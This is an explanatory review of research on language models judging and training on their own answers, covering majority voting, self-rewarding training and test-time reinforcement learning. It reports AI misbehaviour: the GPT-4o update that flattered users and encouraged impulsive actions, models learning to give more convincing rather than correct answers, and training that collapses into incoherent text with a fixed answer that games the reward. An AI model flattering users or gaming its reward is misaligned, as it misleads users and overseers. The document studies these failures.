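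Majority voting also works poorly when errors are hard to spot. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) finds it nearly useless for checking proofs and gets better results by rejecting a proof if any check finds an error. For example, if each check catches a real error 30% of the time, a majority of seven checks catches it 13% of the time, but at least one of the seven catches it 92% of the time. But this rule also raises more false alarms. A 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 30% over seven. The rule therefore suits judges that miss errors, but it would worsen the results of a judge that already rejects most valid unusual solutions.

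### Choosing an answer or counting answers

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared best-of-n with voting. Qwen2.5 models generated eight answers to each of 150 questions per test, then read all eight and picked the one they judged most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared their choice with the most common of the eight answers. In a second comparison, voting used as many generated tokens as best-of-n, including those generated while choosing.

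| Model and test | Model chooses | Most common answer | Effect of choosing, same samples | Effect of choosing, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 points | −7.7 points |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 points | −8.1 points |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 points | −4.9 points |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 points | −14.1 points |
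| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 points | −2.6 points |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 points | −2.4 points |

On the same samples, the differences were statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. The smallest model picked the first answer in the list about three-quarters of the time, so it did little better than a single sample. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than a single sample, which was right 55.7% of the time.

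The smallest model also failed to notice its mistakes when it checked one answer at a time. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which a model tries again if it judges its answer wrong. The model judged every answer correct, although 26% of its answers on GSM8K and 54% on MATH-500 were wrong.

The larger models chose the most common answer more often, which brought their accuracy closer to the vote's. But a selector that mostly agrees with the vote also repeats most of the vote's errors. Mirzaei used a single short prompt and no model above 7 billion parameters, so better instructions or a stronger model might improve the results.

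Other studies find little benefit from self-checking. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a single model that scored its own candidates achieved almost none of the possible improvement on any benchmark. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports little gain across tasks and finds that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Both studies got better results by using other models as checkers.

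### Training on the model's own scores

A model's judgements can also supply the reward for training. An influential early version comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to score a reply. The result is M1.
2. Generate new prompts with a separate, fixed model, and have M1 write four replies to each.
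3. Have M1 score each reply out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Repeat this three times and take the average.
4. Pair the reply with the highest score with the one with the lowest, and discard the pair if the scores are equal.
5. Train M1 on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one. The result is M2.
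6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with M2 to produce M3.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of replies that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% for M1 to 20.4% for M3. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings of pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. But its replies more than doubled in average length, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues note that judges tend to rate longer replies more highly, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect length.

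A later comparison, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), adjusted win rates for length. A Llama-3-8B model trained on its own judgements had win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% after successive rounds. Every round used the same prompts, which may have contributed to the drop.

A judge's preference can have a growing effect even if it stays constant. Song and colleagues describe an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(score/β), where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose the judge gives long replies b extra points whether or not they are right. Each round then multiplies the odds of a long reply by exp(b/β). If b equals β, the odds grow 2.7-fold per round, and the share of long replies rises from 20% to 40%, 65%, 83% and then 93%. The share keeps rising because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already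 shifted towards long replies.

Shared errors make such preferences more influential. If all four replies to a prompt contain the same false claim, the winner and the loser both contain it. Training on that pair doesn't teach the model to drop the claim, and the model learns from whatever else differs, such as length or tone.

### How judge bias changes over rounds

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this kind of drift. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, accepted or rejected its own answers, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Zhou limited the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low and used the reference answers only to measure the results.

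| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the model accepted | 65% | 91% |

In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed. The judge could have become more lenient, so Zhou also had the original model judge the later answers. On a smaller set of questions, the original model's acceptance rate for wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%, which shows that the answers had become more convincing, though not longer. The acceptance rate did not rise this way when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the model's own judgements caused the increase.

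The limit on reasoning matters because it makes the model wrong more often, and the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason in writing, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was only 9 points. Even at low accuracy, the effect appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model as both generator and judge.

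Selection without training produced a similar result. A small Qwen model judged its own solutions to programming problems. With one sample, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When it chose among sixteen samples, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

Accepting a wrong answer may also do more damage than rejecting a right one. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic with artificial errors in the reward. For the same overall amount of error, rewarding wrong answers harmed the final model more than failing to reward right ones.

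Training on a model's own output does not always strengthen its traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then repeatedly trained new copies on the previous model's output. Without a preference signal, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on invented documents, for example, a trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

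Traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO to keep training the same model, always marking the latest model's replies as preferred over the original model's. The traits mostly did not grow when each round started again from the original model. This fits the calculation for long replies, in which a constant preference builds up because each round continues from the last. But Roe and colleagues chose the preference themselves, so their experiment does not show how often real judges have a constant preference.

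Judges tend to prefer their own writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) studied cases where this preference was harmful and found a correlation of 0.63 between judges recognising their own text and preferring it. A survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that self-rewarding training strengthens the preference.

### Reward models and the people who train them

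Many developers use a separate reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the standard method, the reward model gives each reply a score r so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the scores that fit their choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more ratings makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

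Training can turn this mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used for DPO, the idealised update multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model equally likely to write either reply would then flatter 98% of the time. Real training usually stops before it gets this far, and it balances several goals.

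Raters can also reward mistakes. Zhou cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes prefer a convincing reply to a correct one. If most raters believe a popular myth, a reward model may learn to favour replies that repeat it, and best-of-n will then select those replies.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

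The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably added to the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

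Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions among a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically identified flattery as the problem, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because users responded well, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

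OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B tests were not an independent check on the new reward, because both depended partly on whether users liked a reply at the time. Flattery could therefore raise the reward during training and improve the test results afterwards. The testers' impressions came from a different source, but OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the favourable A/B results. The company has since promised to test for flattery before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

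### When judging is easier than answering

Despite these failures, judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The largest Qwen model could use its own checks to nearly triple its accuracy on Sudoku, and GPT 5.4 recognised scores that it could not recall. Self-checking also worked well in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's check of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.753 for a score based on the answer's probability. The same kind of check was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

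A high AUROC does not guarantee better selection. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a judge can score well by recognising which questions are hard. Best-of-n requires the judge to tell right from wrong among answers to the same question. *V1* (2026) argues that models score single answers poorly because they have nothing to compare each answer with, so it has the model compare answers in pairs.

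Judging also improves when the model works out its own answer before assessing another one. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems this way, compared with 20% as a generator with limited reasoning.

This method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming problems, Zhou used it to choose among sixteen programs and measured how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate. The difference fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

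A judge doesn't help when it makes the same mistake as the generator. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it will produce that answer again when acting as the judge and accept the original because the two match.

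## Training on the majority answer

A model can also train on its own answers without judging them. Majority-vote training, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), rewards each sample for matching the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, samples that give it still get the full reward. Even so, accuracy usually rises at first, often by a lot. The losses come later in training, or on particular questions where they don't show in the average.

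### The algorithm

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed almost the same method independently. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a small batch of questions and sample many answers to each from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions and 32 answers per question.
2. Read off the final answer in each text and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label. Texts without a readable final answer do not vote.
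3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
4. Make one reinforcement learning update, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

The pseudo-labels can change as the model changes. If all samples for a question agree, none has an advantage, so the question stops contributing to training.

TTRL trains on the test questions, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on those same questions. Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others.

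### Early gains

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, ran TTRL on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with these results for single samples:

| Test | Before training | Trained on majority answers | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Average | 33.2% | 51.6% | 78.7% |

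The model gained 18 percentage points on average without access to the correct answers. The last column is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because that model trained on the answers to the test questions and could partly memorise them.

A user could also have taken a majority vote among the model's samples without this training. Shafayat and colleagues compared the results of 32-sample votes before and after training on the test questions, and found a noticeable but limited gain. Much of the benefit of training is therefore that one sample now does about as well as a vote did before.

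The method can also help on new problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the model's accuracy on recent AIME and AMC problems. Training on majority answers worked about as well as training on true answers for the MATH and AIME sets. For DAPO, peak accuracy with majority answers was about 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached.

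These results came from a model with extensive mathematical pretraining, which seems to matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved with majority-vote rewards. Qwen2.5-3B improved only briefly on science and collapsed after 500 steps. A small Llama model made modest gains on mathematics after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and larger gains if it had also been pretrained on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text.

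### How training raises the odds

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives how majority-vote training changes a model's answers to a single question. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from a reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives the majority answer with probability q and the new model gives it with probability m. The expected reward is then m. The KL divergence is smallest when all texts that lead to the majority answer grow by the same factor and all other texts shrink by the same factor. The quantity to maximise is therefore

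m − β[m ln(m/q) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − q))].

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m/(1 − m) = exp(1/β) × q/(1 − q).

Training to the optimum for a fixed label multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so an answer with a probability of 60% goes from odds of 1.5 to 4.08, or a probability of 80%. If each later round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the probability rises to 92% and then to 97%. This happens whether or not the majority answer is correct. If it is wrong and the right answer has the other 40%, the probability of the right answer falls to 20%, 8% and 3% over the three rounds.

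Real training makes one gradient update per round, which moves only part of the way to this optimum, so the example shows the direction of training but not its speed. The example also assumes that the reference model is renewed each round. If the base model remained the reference, the probability would stop at 80%. In practice, a fixed reference barely limits the probability. Shafayat and colleagues kept the base model as the reference but set β to 0.001, which makes the factor exp(1,000).

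As He and colleagues show, if the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time. If this happened separately on every question, one sample from the trained model would be exactly as accurate as a majority vote over many samples from the base model, and accuracy would then level off. Yang and colleagues saw something similar on AIME 2024, where agreement among the samples soon reached its ceiling and accuracy levelled off near step 125. On larger training sets, accuracy eventually falls.

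### Collapse to a single answer

When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO with a majority-vote reward, accuracy on the held-out tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training on true answers kept improving accuracy gradually. As accuracy fell in the majority-vote run, the reward and the model's divergence from the base model both rose suddenly.

After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1. These responses earn a perfect reward because the reward depends only on the final answer, which is the same in all samples for each question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) illustrates the same loophole with a hypothetical model that answers 0 to every mathematics problem.

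The odds calculation for a single question does not explain this collapse. The answer 1 cannot have been the original majority answer to most of the problems, so the majority answers must have changed. The model had trained on only about half of the problems when accuracy began to fall, since one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step. Training on earlier problems, rather than repeated training on the same ones, must therefore have changed the model's answers to later problems through shared parameters. Giving the same answer to every problem is a simple way to raise the reward on all of them at once.

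The size of the training set also affects stability. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO with 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. suggest that a model's answers to a small set of problems soon all agree, which leaves it nothing more to learn. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. In their experiment, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the base model as the one trained on 32. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the effect of set size helps explain why TTRL can look stable on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

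Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every held-out test, so a validation set of 1% of DAPO, with true answers, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Training on easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the base model's samples agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes and came close to the accuracy of training on all of DAPO with true answers.
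- **Keeping the labels fixed.** They took all majority votes from the base model before training began. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the peak with changing labels.

Fixed labels work, which supports the explanation above. If the labels cannot change, a model that answers 1 to everything earns almost no reward. But fixing the labels leaves any wrong majority answer in the training data. Of the remedies, only the first uses an outside signal. Checking votes with tools also uses one.

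### Five rewards without an answer key

Majority voting is one of several rewards that a model can compute from its own output. He and colleagues compared five of them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
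| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low uncertainty at each token, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from how each reward depends on length. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a text of 10 tokens scores 0.90 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.37. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty, but a model can raise the average by repeating phrases that are easy to predict.

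Training on the majority answer initially matched or exceeded training on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of samples, the update batch size and the strength of the KL penalty, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the DAPO dataset.

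They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the settings only affect when it happens. This is well supported for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but less so for other models. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A 1.5B Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse during the experiment, and more than 80% of its rewards still matched those that true answers would have given.

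He et al. also trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On two problems the answer at temperature zero changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

This experiment used trajectory-level entropy, so it is only indirect evidence about majority voting. The two corrections also show that the model's initial preference does not always determine the outcome. On those problems, the highest-reward sample was usually right even while the model's temperature-zero answer was wrong.

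### Losing right answers during training

Average accuracy can rise even as the model gets worse at some questions. If the right answer has a 45% chance of being sampled and a single wrong answer has the other 55%, the right answer wins a majority vote of eight samples about 39% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and a vote of 64 samples only about 21% of the time. Each time it loses, training makes it less likely, so it wins later votes even less often.

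*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a short period early in training when right answers can still compete with wrong ones. The study followed individual questions during TTRL, using 64 votes per question. For Llama-3.2-3B, on the MATH-500 questions that were always wrong or got worse during training, the right answer received about 58% of votes at the start and almost none in the last third. Questions that got worse rarely recovered.

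The fall to almost zero is partly because Lin and colleagues chose questions that all ended badly. The timing is more informative. At first the leading answer changed often from one step to the next, then it changed rarely, and accuracy on the test visibly fell only after that. A developer can measure how often the leading answer changes without knowing the right answers.

Across three models and two tests, the models got worse on 21.6% of questions and learned only 0.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that damage was 31 times as common as learning, but they used a stricter threshold for learning. A question counted as degraded if at least 50% of its samples were right at first and this share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counted as learned only if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%, so an improvement from 20% to 90% did not count.

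The share of questions that degraded also differed greatly between the three models. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Because MATH-500 supplied 500 of the 530 questions in the combined figure, Llama accounts for nearly four-fifths of all degraded cases.

In most of these cases, the right answer did not start in the minority, because the definition requires it to have at least half of the samples at first. Majority voting on each question alone should usually have strengthened it. Interference between questions is a more likely cause, and a set of 500 questions is about the size at which He and colleagues saw their model collapse.

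Llama's reported accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the drop on the degraded questions. The share of correct samples on those questions fell by 63 percentage points on average, so it averaged at most 37% at the end. Even if all the other questions ended as high as their categories allow, overall accuracy would be only about 45%. The reported accuracy may come from an earlier point in training.

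### A remedy that uses no labels

Lin and colleagues add three rules to TTRL:

1. If the leading answer to a question has changed often in the last five steps, reduce the reward for agreeing with it.
2. On the same questions, give a small reward to any other answer that has at least a quarter of the votes.
3. If answers to a question once competed but one now dominates, skip most further updates on that question.

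These are the average accuracies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

The largest relative gain over TTRL was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B improved from 15.6% to 24.1%. The benchmark has only 30 questions, so this is a difference of two or three questions.

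The rules mainly preserve right answers the model already had. For Llama on MATH-500, they cut the share of questions on which the model got worse, including smaller declines, from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share it answered correctly throughout rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. But the share it newly learned to answer rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, and it still always answered about 35% of the questions incorrectly.

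Without labels, the second rule cannot separate right minority answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues found that giving minority answers too much weight lowered accuracy for this reason. The rules work best when the model's initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and their settings may need tuning for each set of questions.

### Why the race between two close answers ends early

When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance can decide which one training makes permanent. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the probability that each one wins. They count a question as locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 locked-in questions.

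The calculation tracks the lead of the first answer over the second, measured as ln(p₁/p₂). A split of 55% to 45%, for example, is a lead of 0.20. Each update has two effects on this lead. On average, it widens the lead, because the more likely answer wins more votes. It also adds a random change, because each vote uses only a few samples. A simplified version is

lead after the step = (1 + a) × lead before the step + random change,

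where a is the average growth per step. After n steps, the lead equals (1 + a)^n times the sum of the starting lead and all the random changes, with the change from step k divided by (1 + a)^k. The winner depends on whether this sum is positive or negative.

Early random changes therefore count for much more than later ones. If a is 0.1, a change in the first step has 91% of its full weight, and one in the thirtieth step has 6%. By then, the leading answer is usually too far ahead for an unlucky vote to matter, even if it has not yet reached 95%.

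For small training steps, the weighted sum of random changes is approximately normal. The runner-up wins if this sum is large enough to cancel the starting lead. If s is the standard deviation of the sum, then

chance that the runner-up wins = P(Z > starting lead / s),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The chance is 50% with no lead, 16% with a lead of s, and 2.3% with a lead of 2s. In one simulation with ten options and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time, as the formula predicts for a lead of about half of s.

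Because s is proportional to the square root of the step size, cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves s and makes the early leader more likely to win. This helps only if the leader is right. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions. On these questions, a chance run of votes for the runner-up could lead to the right answer.

The formula treats each answer's score as separate, but in a real network the answers share parameters. When training lowers the probability of unpopular answers, it can also lower one of the two most probable answers more than the other. The most probable answer can then be overtaken even without unlucky sampling. Hwang and colleagues found that the formula fitted real training only when they set its step size to 12 to 40 times the actual value.

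They therefore measured, before training, how an update to each answer would affect the others, and used these measurements to simulate training. They tested the simulation on two Qwen models and one Llama model with ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The simulation used none of the actual outcomes, but its forecasts were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to them. Its predicted probabilities were sometimes too extreme or not extreme enough, depending on the language model.

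Questions trained together also influenced one another. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, close to the forecast of 67%. It would have won 83% of the time if each question had been trained separately. Interference between questions can make the leading answer lose even when training stops well short of a general collapse.

In all these experiments, the model answered with a single token, one of ten option letters, without reasoning first, so researchers can measure exactly how an update changes each answer's probability. In the mathematics experiments of Lin and colleagues, many different texts can lead to the same answer, and an update can change the reasoning as well as the result. Their finding that right answers disappear early is consistent with an early race, but nobody has shown that the formula gives the right probabilities for long reasoning. Hwang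 and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open, so that developers can use a limited supply of true answers on those questions.

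## Why wrong majority labels can still improve a model

If majority-vote training affected each question separately, the trained model's single-sample accuracy could at best match the accuracy of a large vote from the base model. Some results exceed this limit. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a TTRL run in which the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, single samples were also more accurate than the original vote. The most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 90 of the 500 questions, although training did not use the reference answers.

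### Right rewards from wrong labels

A wrong majority label does less harm than it seems to if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose none of 16 samples is right and the most common answer appears three times. Those three samples are wrongly rewarded, but the other 13 correctly get no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a case in which, at the start of training, only 37% of majority labels were right but 92% of rewards were.

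This does not help with shared errors. When 14 samples for Question B give the common wrong answer and two give the right one, all 16 rewards are wrong. Any correction has to come from training on other questions.

### One update for many questions

Each training step adds up the gradients of a batch of questions and applies the sum to the model's parameters. A question's gradient is the change in parameters that would most quickly raise the expected reward on that question. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a question's output came from its own gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the share was 0.09% to 0.38% for two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.83% in a batch of 64.

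These percentages understate the influence of a question's own label, because the measure grows with the square of the step size. A share of 0.38% corresponds to a movement about 6% as large as the one the whole batch produces, and a share of 0.83% to one about 9% as large. The share is also larger in small batches. With 16 questions, the number Shafayat and colleagues used, the share was about 1% and 3% for the Qwen3 models and 26% for Llama.

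In large batches, the other questions still have far more influence than a question's own label. The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong but at least one sample was right. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a small step along the majority-vote update would make the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The other questions' effect in favour of the right answer was about ten times as strong as the effect of the question's own label, and almost exactly as strong as it would have been with true labels.

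The study does not identify what the questions have in common, but part of it is likely the habit of finishing with a readable answer. When the same model was trained on true answers, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Majority voting also gives no reward to responses without a readable answer, so it would teach the same habit even with wrong labels.

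### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority labels, G_mv, with the update from true answers, G_gold, by splitting it into two parts:

G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E.

Here E is perpendicular to G_gold. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true update that majority labels fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, written R, and it turns the update away from the true direction. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, is

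cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

Misdirection depends on the number of wrong labels and on whether their effects add up. If a share ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong labels, then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here s_e is the typical length of one question's error, and s_g is the typical length of its true gradient. The error coherence ρ_e is the average alignment between errors from different questions, and ρ_g is the same average for the true gradients. The factor 1 + (N − 1)r from the formula for the effective number of votes appears twice, once for the errors and once for the true gradients.

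For example, suppose half of the labels are wrong, errors and true gradients have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value measured for Qwen3-4B-Base. Misdirection then depends on batch size as follows:

| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

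Unrelated label errors cancel out in a large batch, even when half of the labels are wrong, but errors that share a direction bias training at any batch size.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were nearly unrelated. On questions with a wrong majority answer, the average cosine between the errors of two questions was about 0.0002, no higher than for a random reward, while the average for the true gradients was 0.0066. At the start of training, misdirection was 0.43 and the cosine between the full updates was 0.93. Misdirection rose to 0.62 at step 10, which Wilson and colleagues could not explain. By step 20, it had fallen to 0.24 and the cosine had risen to 0.97.

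Estimating the cosine for a very large batch requires correcting for differences between questions. Two updates from different questions do not match perfectly even when both use true answers. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.842, compared with 0.831 for two majority-vote updates and 0.834 for one of each. The corrected cosine is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. For all five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error.

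This comparison leaves out questions whose samples are all right or all wrong, because training with true answers produces no gradient on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 92 of the 256 questions in the batch were left out for this reason. Including them barely changed the corrected cosine but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, majority labels produce no gradient either, so only training on other questions can change the answer.

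### Random and systematic errors

Wilson and colleagues tested the importance of coherence by deliberately corrupting the rewards. They took responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored them against the true answers, and flipped some of the rewards. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other, they withheld rewards from the longest right responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. These are the corrected cosines with the true update:

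| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. With 20% random flips, a right response is rewarded 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The average difference in reward is 0.6 instead of 1, so the expected update points the same way but is 60% as long. In general, random flips at a rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε. Flips by length do not cancel, because they push the model towards shorter responses on every question. At about 31%, the cosine is negative, so the update points partly away from the true one.

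How much harm errors do depends on their size and their direction relative to the true update, as well as their coherence across questions. A reward model's errors were more coherent than those of the length rule, but its corrected cosine was 0.98.

The test covers only the direction of an update at the start of training. Training runs reviewed by Gupta and Joshi broadly support the distinction between random and systematic errors but also show its limits. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when a random 40% of questions had their rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula for random flips predicts only slower learning.

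In another study in the survey, Zhu and colleagues used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. Pass@k for k above 1 fell below the base model's. A model's own errors can therefore do lasting harm over a full training run, even if their effects nearly cancel in a single update.

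### Repairs on questions outside the training data

The most direct evidence that training can correct shared errors comes from questions the model did not train on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority labels and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, with 64 samples each. Before training, the most common answer was wrong on 66 problems. After 20 training steps, the most common answer was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%).

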